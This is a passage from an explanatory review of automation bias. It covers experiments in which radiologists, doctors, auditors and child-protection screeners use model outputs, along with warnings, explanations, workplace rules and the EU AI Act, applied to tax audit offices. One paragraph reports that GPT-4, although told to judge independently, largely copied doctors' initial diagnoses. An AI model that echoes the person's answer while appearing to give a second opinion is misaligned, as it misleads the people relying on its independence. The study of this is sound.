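At least 30 days after the first round, Chen and colleagues had the same eight radiologists judge 100 prostate cases with the software's verdict on the screen from the start. Half the cases were new, and the radiologists had just seen a summary of their own accuracy and the software's, so the order wasn't the only change. The software was right in 76% of these cases, and the radiologists in 70% of their readings. On the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists were right 66% of the time when they had answered before seeing the verdict and 65% when they saw it from the start.

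The table shows how often people gave the right final answer in each order. The dog X-ray figures cover only findings that radiologists normally agree on. The mammogram figures show how often radiologists did not follow the altered advice.

| | Correct output, shown first | Correct output, shown second | Wrong output, shown first | Wrong output, shown second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
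| Prostate scans (Chen and colleagues) | 82% | 80% | 32% | 35% |
| Criminal cases (Agudo and colleagues, first experiment) | – | – | 37% | 43% |
| Mammograms (AuntMinnieEurope) | – | – | 64% | 66% |

People who judged a case before seeing the model's output did slightly better in all four experiments when the output was wrong, and slightly worse when it was correct in both experiments that allow the comparison. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but the pattern would be expected if a first look simply weakens the output's influence.

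If an unguided first look does protect the final judgement, its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a first look lowers accuracy by two percentage points when the model's output is right and raises it by four when the output is wrong. An office would then see no net change with a model that is wrong in a third of cases, and would lose accuracy with a better model. The office may not know whether its model's error rate is above or below a third, especially after a change in the law.

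Earlier experiments with online participants also gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which recording a prediction before seeing the model's slightly improved accuracy, and another in which the order made no detectable difference. In a third, people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

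Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied when 70 US doctors saw a model's assessment of a case. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. One group of 27 doctors saw the model's assessment before giving their own, while the other 43 wrote their own first and could then revise it.

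Doctors who wrote their own assessment first averaged 75% before they saw the model's and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the model's assessment from the start averaged 85%, and the model alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups of doctors could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the model's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers did not separate cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong.

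These doctors changed their answers far more readily than the radiologists did. After they saw the model's assessment, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The model was much more accurate than they were, and its output listed their diagnoses beside its own, with comments on each. They could also add an idea from the model without abandoning everything they had written. So people can still change their minds after an unguided first look if the output gives them a reason to reconsider.

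Whether people find more by looking unguided first than by seeing the output from the start depends on how readily they accept corrections. In the earlier invented example, radiologists found 74 of 100 cancers alone and 81 with marks on the screen from the start. If they looked first and then accepted good corrections as rarely as the prostate radiologists did, they would add four of the 15 marked cancers they had missed and give up about one of the nine unmarked cancers they had found, for a total of 77. To beat 81, they would have to accept more than half of the marks on cancers they had missed.

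### What the first record still provides

According to AuntMinnieEurope, a safer way of working may still require an unaided first reading and a record of it. The mammogram results only weakly support this as a way to prevent errors. The better reason for doing it is that the record lets an office measure how its model influences people.

Without that record, an office can't tell how often the software changed people's answers. In the first round of the prostate study, the record shows that radiologists switched to the software's answer 37 times and were right to do so 29 times. In the second round, their answers matched the software's in 627 of 800 readings, but nobody can tell how many of those answers they would have given without the software.

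The record can also expose deliberate steering. If a manager inflates the predicted amounts, auditors' final figures will tend to rise above their first ones. The office could notice that gap growing long before an appeal settled any of the cases. The gap alone wouldn't prove that someone had tampered with the model, because a better model could also move many findings in one direction, but it would give the office a reason to investigate.

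An unguided first judgement is useful only if the person making it has examined the case. In *Who Goes First?*, every answer started as "no" and every probability at 0%, and radiologists left about three quarters of the probabilities at 0%. Most of the findings were absent, so many of those answers were probably correct. But the data don't show whether a radiologist ruled a finding out or never looked for it. A tax examiner's form should therefore start blank and require an entry for each issue, even if the entry is "not examined".

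The office also has to hide the auditor's first finding from the model. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, even when the doctor's answer was in the conversation. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answer first, and 3% when it had not. The model seems to have copied the doctors, which made its second opinion less independent than it looked. This could also explain some of the advantage for doctors who saw the model's assessment first, because the other group received one that drew more on their own answers.

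If an audit office asks a language model for a second opinion and includes the examiner's finding in the request, the model might agree that the caterer's van deduction is excessive because the examiner said so. To prevent this, the office can generate and store the model's output before the examiner's finding enters the system, and reveal that output only after the finding is locked.

### The cost in time and disagreements

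The experiments give different estimates of how much time an unguided first look adds. Fogliato and colleagues found almost no difference, with radiologists averaging 189 seconds per X-ray when they saw the output at once and 191 when they answered first. But individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the prostate study, the median reading took 145 seconds when radiologists answered first and 116 when they saw the software's verdict immediately, but they did the immediate readings later, when they had more practice. The doctors took 9% longer per case when they wrote first, which could be chance, and 15% longer when the six who did not follow the instructions are excluded.

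The difference could be larger in audits, because a radiologist has to look at the whole scan with or without flags, while an examiner who has flags can skip much of the file. An office can limit the added time by requiring an unguided first finding only in a random sample of cases. If an unguided review takes 15% longer and covers one case in ten, total examination time rises by 1.5%.

The office also has to decide what happens when the auditor and the model disagree. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should judge first, an AI system should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. This takes the final decision away from the auditor, who may either cling to a first answer or give it up too easily. It would also create a lot of work, since the radiologists and the software initially disagreed in 30% of the prostate readings.

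The extra reviewer would have to settle more than 60% of the disagreements correctly to justify that work. The software was right in 60% of them, while the radiologists' final answers were right in only 51%, so always siding with the software would have been more accurate than letting the radiologists decide. The reviewer should also not know which answer came from the software, or its influence could return at the last stage.

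Another option is to combine several people's judgements. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final answers in the first round, the vote was right in 73% of cases and the software in 69%. In the second round, the vote was right in 75% of cases and the software in 76%. Few audit offices could assign eight people to one return.

Referring disagreements for another opinion is harder when the finding is an amount, because an auditor's figure and a model's prediction will almost never match exactly. The office would have to decide beforehand how large a gap requires referral, as financial auditors do when they compare their own expectation with a client's figure.

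## Do explanations, warnings and training protect auditors?

Having auditors judge a case before they see the model's output takes time, and they may still abandon a right answer once they see it. Many offices would rather show the output from the start and help auditors notice when it is wrong. Explanations are meant to make bad output easier to recognise. Warnings are meant to make auditors check more often, and training to make those checks more accurate. Prompts and reminders of responsibility are meant to stop auditors from accepting an answer without thinking.

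Explanations, warnings and training can also backfire by making auditors distrust the model in all cases. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and auditors follow it in 95% of those 90 and in half of the other ten. If a warning lowers both rates by ten percentage points, auditors reject one more wrong finding but also nine more correct ones. They may reach some of those nine by themselves, but the warning could easily do more harm than good. Researchers testing a remedy therefore need to measure its effect both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

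### Explanations that reassure

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't improve the accuracy of decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study, people seemed to treat an explanation as a sign that the system deserved trust. In another, complex explanations overloaded participants.

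A larger study tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a biased model. In it, 457 clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations did not significantly help.

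Studies that report only average accuracy can't show whether explanations make people more likely to accept a model's mistakes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that adding explanations to AI support didn't significantly improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), adding them raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when explanations were added, though the second gain could be due to chance. Explanations could have produced any of these averages by making people follow a good model more often.

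Explaining an AI system's methods more fully likewise made the audit managers in Commerford and Holman's experiment rely on it more. This greater reliance is an improvement only if the system is right.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

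The figures reported by Spitzer and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. When the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of readings. When a plain diagnosis was wrong, they did so in 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The advantage of reasoning seems to have come instead from the model being right slightly more often (in 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning and 15 without) and from radiologists being somewhat readier to accept correct answers that came with it. In the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, though this comparison leaves out cases where it might have mattered most.

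Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they still gave it in 63% to 80% of readings, even though the right one was lower on the list in three of the seven cases. The fingerprint examiners who worked from ranked lists made a similar mistake. A ranked list is probably not a reliable way for a tax office to get examiners to consider alternatives.

### Something to check

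An explanation helps an auditor catch a model's mistake only if checking it would give a different result when the model is wrong. Suppose a model flags a caterer's van deduction, with the explanation that van costs are high for the caterer's income. That is true whether or not the deduction is legitimate, so it makes the flag more convincing without testing it. If the explanation is instead that the mileage log lists the same trip twice, the auditor can open the log and will find the error if the trip appears only once.

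Suppose 80% of a model's flags are correct. If its explanations sound plausible 90% of the time whether the flag is right or wrong, a plausible explanation leaves the chance that the flag is correct at 80%. Now suppose the model cites a record, and the record supports the claim for 90% of correct flags but only 20% of wrong ones. The examiner has to open the record to check, but finding that it supports the claim raises the chance that the flag is correct to about 95%, and finding that it doesn't lowers the chance to about 33%.

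Romeo and Conti cite a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people value easy explanations more when the task is hard. An explanation of a maze solution is easy to check because anyone can trace the proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. A heatmap on a mammogram is harder to check, since it shows where the software found something suspicious but not whether the suspicion is justified. Heatmaps appeared to help in Pesapane's experiment. But according to Romeo and Conti, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study of 92 radiologists, found that heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong.

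### Three experiments with warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings make people less likely to follow a biased AI. Participants classified pictures of tissue from patients with an invented disease by judging whether each had more dark or light cells. They classified 60 pictures with a simulated AI's recommendation on the screen and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on pictures with the same 40/60 split between the two colours.

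The first experiment had 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments had 198 and 243 participants, recruited online, and used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of picture on which the AI was always wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

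| | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

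In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message significantly reduced errors in the second half of the assisted pictures, while "80% correct" did not. The effects of the two messages did not differ significantly, however, so the experiment doesn't establish that the wording mattered. Vicente and Matute conclude that offices should emphasise errors over accuracy, which may still be good advice.

The general warning worked in the second experiment, and its effect lasted after the AI was removed. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. The researchers argue that it still protected them afterwards, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant either.

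People who had received no warning also knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, they estimated its error rate at 22% on average, when the true rate was 17%. But they did not know which recommendations to doubt. An office that knows its model has been unreliable on vehicle deductions since a change in the law could tell examiners so. None of the three experiments tested such a warning.

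The warnings don't seem to have made people reject good advice. In the second experiment, both groups misclassified about 6% of the pictures with the opposite colour split, on which the AI was right. But the task was easy enough that people could usually do it without the AI, whereas an examiner who ignores a correct flag about unreported income may have no other way to find that income.

The errors that remained after the AI's removal are a problem for audit offices that use unguided or blind reviews to check a model. An examiner who has worked with a flawed model for years may have learned to make the same mistakes, and would then repeat them even on cases where the software hides the model's output. Some reviewers of control cases should therefore have little or no experience with that model.

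### What experience protects against

In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
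| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns come from assisted readings, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no unaided comparison, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The figures therefore can't show how much accuracy radiologists lost by using AI, though people often read them that way. Very experienced radiologists might have rated fewer than 82.3% of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured the response to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use.

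Newer studies also find that experience helps, at least against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both conditions. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't show that experienced readers are immune.

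Experience seems to give less protection against omission errors. Romeo and Conti report that in the 2023 experiment, omission errors were similar at all levels of experience. The readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study were experienced, yet they found far fewer of the cancers the software missed when they used it than when they worked without it. An experienced examiner can recognise that a flagged deduction is normal for a caterer, but that skill doesn't help with an issue the examiner never looks at.

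Skill at reading evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw AI estimates that conflicted with the image. In 19.4% of the cases where they rated the image correctly, they still changed how they would manage the patient to follow the wrong estimate. An auditor could read a mileage log correctly and still disallow the deduction to follow a model's wrong flag.

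There is little evidence on whether training can replace years of experience. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which 40 university students evaluated loans, and those who were given relevant knowledge of lending relied less on wrong predictions. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations about wounds, but the training was not assigned at random. Teaching people about AI may be less reliable. In another study, of 9,000 people, those with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with the most knowledge were best at judging it. A short course might give auditors only moderate knowledge. If an office has one day for training, this evidence favors teaching the subject being audited, such as vehicle deductions, before machine learning.

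### Prompts and reminders of responsibility

Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. Some of the 199 participants had to ask for the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to decide for themselves first. These three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who only received explanations, and did about as well when the advice was right. They also liked the systems less, because using them took more effort. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, and an office can't assume that all its auditors enjoy it.

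A popular suggestion is to make people feel responsible for their decisions, as Dratsch recommended in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both this and a warning. Its 93 participants, mostly students, acted as recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, and each time it scored three of the ten wrongly. One group read that such systems make errors and that they should check the scores. Another read that they were legally responsible for verifying the scores and would have to explain their choices.

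The warned group checked more, opening an average of 15 pages of detailed information for the first job, compared with 8 in a control group. But they chose no more of the right applicants, and they rated their own decisions more highly. The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible without changing how much they checked or whom they chose. All the groups in *Check the box!* chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so neither message could have improved their choices much. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer only for the outcome.

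A sense of ownership seemed to make the auditors in Li and colleagues' experiment more vigilant. They gained it by helping to develop the charts, which may be why it had more effect than a paragraph of instructions.

Prompts can also discourage checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, a task much like auditing. Participants were more likely to accept wrong figures when they had to correct any error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. If an examiner can accept a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages acceptance. Offices should require the same amount of work for either decision.

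### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports them as protection against a wrong model.

| Remedy | When the model is wrong | When the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warnings about errors | Fewer errors in two of three experiments | No sign that people rejected good advice, but the task was easy |
| 2. Prompts to think first | Fewer errors in one experiment | Little change |
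| 3. Experience and subject training | Fewer false alarms accepted, little protection against omissions | Similar accuracy at all levels of experience |
| 4. Explanations | Usually no protection | Sometimes higher accuracy |
| 5. Reminders of responsibility | No effect on checking or choices | Not measured separately |

The ranking is close at the top. Warnings come first because researchers have tested them in more experiments, but the participants were members of the public and students. The evidence on experience comes from professionals, which makes it more relevant to auditors, but researchers can't randomly assign people different amounts of experience. Explanations would rank higher if offices used only those that auditors can check against a record.

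General distrust of a model doesn't belong on the list of protections. In one study that Romeo and Conti describe, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors with it but underestimated what it could do. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but those people were already sceptical before the study. Making other auditors sceptical might not make them equally careful, and it could make their findings worse if the model is right more often than they are.

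Even with a warning, much of the bias remains. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had been warned misclassified 32% of the pictures the AI got wrong, compared with 4% for people who had never seen its recommendations. A warning is easy to give, so an office may as well give one, but it is a poor substitute for hiding the output when the office needs an independent check.

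## Do workplace rules steer auditors more than psychology does?

An auditor who accepts a wrong flag may believe it, or may have decided that rejecting it isn't worth the trouble. Rejecting a flag can mean an hour of paperwork, a conversation with a supervisor, or blame if the taxpayer turns out to have cheated. Warnings and explanations are meant to change what auditors believe, so they won't do much for an auditor who already thinks the flag is wrong but accepts it anyway.

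### Accepting a flag you think is wrong

Suppose an examiner counts all trouble in hours. Accepting a wrong flag costs *W* hours on average, because the taxpayer may appeal. Rejecting a correct flag costs *R* hours of explaining to management, and rejecting any flag takes *c* hours of paperwork. If the examiner thinks the flag is wrong with probability *p*, accepting it costs *pW* and rejecting it costs (1 − *p*)*R* + *c*. Rejecting is less trouble only if

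*p* > (*R* + *c*) / (*W* + *R*)

If *W* and *R* are both four hours and there is no paperwork, the examiner should reject any flag that is more likely wrong than right. With two hours of paperwork, the examiner should reject a flag only if more than 75% sure that it is wrong. If management also treats missed fraud three times as severely, so that *R* is 12 hours, that threshold rises to 87.5%. An examiner who was 80% sure that the caterer's van deduction was legitimate would then disallow it, without having misjudged the evidence. To an outsider, this looks the same as the strong form of automation bias.

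The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when an office changes one thing at a time.

| Change | If the display sways auditors' judgement | If rules make disagreement costly |
|---|---|---|
| Show the flag later, keep the rules | Auditors accept fewer wrong flags | Little change |
| Drop the paperwork, keep the display | Little change | Auditors accept fewer wrong flags |
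| Ask auditors for a confidential opinion | It matches the official finding | It often differs from the official finding |

Rules can't be the whole explanation. People classifying tissue pictures in Vicente and Matute's experiments needed nobody's approval to contradict the AI, and they still copied many of its errors. But even a little extra work matters, as Beck and colleagues found when they required people to correct any errors they flagged.

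### Last year's answer, already filled in

The closest evidence from auditing concerns workpapers, the documents in which auditors record their work. Audit firms often give these to staff with last year's risk ratings already entered. The ratings come from colleagues rather than a model, but the auditor is in much the same position as one whose software has filled in a predicted amount, because in both cases leaving the entry unchanged counts as agreeing with it.

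Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, asked 111 junior auditors from several firms to rate 19 risks at an invented client on a scale of 1 to 5. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. About half the auditors got a pre-filled form and the rest got a blank one. Everyone could open last year's ratings in a separate file, so both groups had the same information.

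About half of each group also read a message in which their firm's leaders told them to concentrate on whether each risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. The leaders added that correctly raising a rating helps the team find misstatements, and that correctly lowering one saves time.

| | Changed risks moved in the right direction (of 14) | Unchanged risks left alone (of 5) |
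|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled form | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank form | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Pre-filled form and message | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank form and message | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Among auditors who did not see the message, those with pre-filled forms caught 2.4 fewer changes than those with blank ones. Bonner, Majors and Ritter had found the same problem in 2018. The message changed what the firm asked for but left the form as it was, and auditors with pre-filled forms who read it caught nearly two more changes than those who did not. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time.

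Bonner and Majors conclude that the message fully removed the harm from pre-filling, but their data don't show this. When both groups had read the message, auditors with pre-filled forms still caught 0.85 fewer changes than those with blank forms. The evidence that the message narrowed the gap at all is also weak. If it had no effect, a change in the gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about 13% of the time.

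Two milder reminders had failed in the 2018 experiment. Both told auditors to be sceptical and not to rely only on what they knew from earlier audits, and one included an example from the task. Instructions to be responsible have also had disappointing results in other experiments. The newer message probably worked better because it made the job easier. An auditor who suspected that a risk had risen from 3 no longer had to decide whether it was now a 4 or a 5.

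Bonner and Majors suggest that auditors stick with a pre-filled rating because the firm seems to endorse it, because a mistake made by doing nothing feels less regrettable, and because changing the rating takes effort. The message helped most among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure, and among those who cared less about accuracy. These patterns fit the endorsement and effort explanations, though the statistical support is thin. The researchers' measures of regret showed no effect.

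A pre-filled form therefore involves both psychology and workplace rules. Auditors see it on a screen, but part of its influence comes from what they think their employer wants and how much work it takes to disagree. Changing the form and changing the instructions both made a difference here.

Pre-filling also helps auditors rate unchanged risks correctly. Those with pre-filled forms did so 91% of the time, compared with 63% for those with blank forms. At the rates measured in the experiment without the message, pre-filled forms would produce more correct ratings overall if fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed. In the experiment 74% had, which is probably unusually high for a real client. A firm could still prefer blank forms, because a missed increase in risk can lead the team to test too little.

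### A recommendation that needs a supervisor to overturn

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, set an approval rule for the cases a model scores highest. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, the county's screeners have used it when deciding whether to investigate reports of child neglect. A screener reads the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool. Like the tool in the Colorado trial, it normally displays a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home.

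If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The report then goes to investigation unless a supervisor approves closing it. In 2018 the county added a low-risk notice that recommends against investigating, but screeners can disregard it without approval. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

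The researchers compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool was introduced. The tool raised investigation rates mainly among reports with the highest scores, where the approval rule usually applied. Grimon and Mills found that teams in Colorado, who were free to disregard the score, did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

Racial gaps followed a similar pattern. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. After the tool was introduced, the gap shrank by 3.3 points overall. Among the highest-scoring reports, it shrank by 6.0 points, or 65% of the earlier gap in that group. The overall gap partly returned in later years, but the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted. This would make sense if the approval rule had a more lasting effect than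 the score shown on screen.

The county changed the display and the rule at the same score. For reports above that score, screeners saw an alarming notice and also needed approval to close the report, so comparing reports above and below it can't separate the notice's effect from the rule's. The county could separate them by showing the notice for every report above the score and requiring approval for a randomly chosen half of those reports.

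Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer misses, meaning cases where staff closed a report and a child in it entered foster care within six months. Misses fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a rule that sends more high-scoring reports to investigation leaves fewer to be missed, even if nobody's judgement improves. The rule also adds investigations that don't lead to foster care, and these did increase among the highest scores.

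Such investigations became less common at low and medium scores, where no binding rule applied. This is better evidence that the score itself helped staff choose. However, the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, and two of its three researchers built the tool and still work with the county.

The rule didn't stop screeners from noticing mistakes. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, although the rules had not changed. The fault affected only a small fraction of reports, and the wrong scores were usually close to the right ones, so this was a limited test of how screeners would handle a badly wrong score.

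A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. If a screener persuades a supervisor to close a high-scoring report and a child is then hurt, both will have to explain why they departed from the county's protocol. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that recommendations affected judges in ways that predictions alone did not. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation to release a defendant have some protection from blame if the defendant commits another crime. Marking a return "examine" may therefore influence audit staff more than showing them only the score.

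### When agreement is the target

An employer can measure staff by how closely they agree with a model. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, down from an earlier target of 3%.

One percent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. Staff had almost no room to disagree with the prediction if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

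Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota the same month, alleging that it had used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead, and dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

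If STAT's account is right, close agreement between staff and the algorithm would be weak evidence that staff trusted it. Teaching them about automation bias wouldn't help while the target remained. A tax office could create the same problem less visibly, for example by counting overrides in an examiner's annual review.

### Officials who almost never disagree

Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues, who modelled their experiments on it, cite a 2021 report by Saura and Aragó that officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2% of the time. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which only 18% of the prisoners the tool classified as high-risk went on to reoffend. The screen shows officials the tool's rating but not the 18% figure, and they press one button to validate the rating or another to modify it.

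These two figures measure different things, although people often cite them together as evidence of automation bias. Officials disagreed with 3.2% of all ratings, including low ones that may usually be right, while the 18% reoffending rate covers only prisoners the tool rated high-risk. A high-risk rating also doesn't have to mean that a prisoner will probably reoffend. If 9% of the other prisoners reoffended, those rated high-risk would be twice as likely to do so, and an official could reasonably leave the rating in place.

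A low override rate can result from either excellent or very poor checking. Suppose one office's model is wrong in 4% of cases, and its staff correct 75% of the errors. Another office's model is wrong in 20% of cases, and its staff correct 15% of the errors. If neither office overrides any correct outputs, both have an override rate of 3%, but the first misses one error per 100 cases and the second misses 17.

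An office can know that its staff accept too many of a model's errors without knowing why. Officials in Catalonia might defer to the tool, be unaware of how often it is wrong, or want to avoid responsibility for a released prisoner's next crime. The direction of their overrides would provide a clue. Officials who fear blame should raise risk ratings more readily than they lower them, whereas officials who defer to the tool should seldom do either. Similarly, tax examiners who fear blame should freely add issues to the model's list but hardly ever remove one.

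### What the law and auditing standards require

Legislators and standard-setters have started to mention automation bias, but mainly as something people should be aware of. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the people overseeing a system must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first EU provision to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

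The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight do not yet apply to the systems that matter most here. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It did not change what the oversight duties require. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time, and she considers the wider package of amendments more cosmetic than real.

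Even then, many of the tools auditors use will probably remain outside these rules. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. But under the Act's preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Many models that select tax returns may therefore not qualify as high-risk.

Financial auditors have similar reason to think that their audit software falls outside the high-risk category. In its guidance for members, *Fragen und Antworten zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der WP-Praxis* (2026), the German chamber of public accountants (Wirtschaftsprüferkammer, WPK) gives software for screening job applicants as its example of a high-risk system that an audit firm might use.

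Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for assigning responsibility to the wrong party. The provider controls the screen design and instructions. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, controls workload, training and working conditions, and would also set any approval rule or agreement target. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it as covering the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes.

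Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. A provider could try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual while the deployer made every override take two hours. Or a provider worried about compliance might design its system to encourage overrides. The deployer and the people whose cases it decides would then suffer when staff rejected correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

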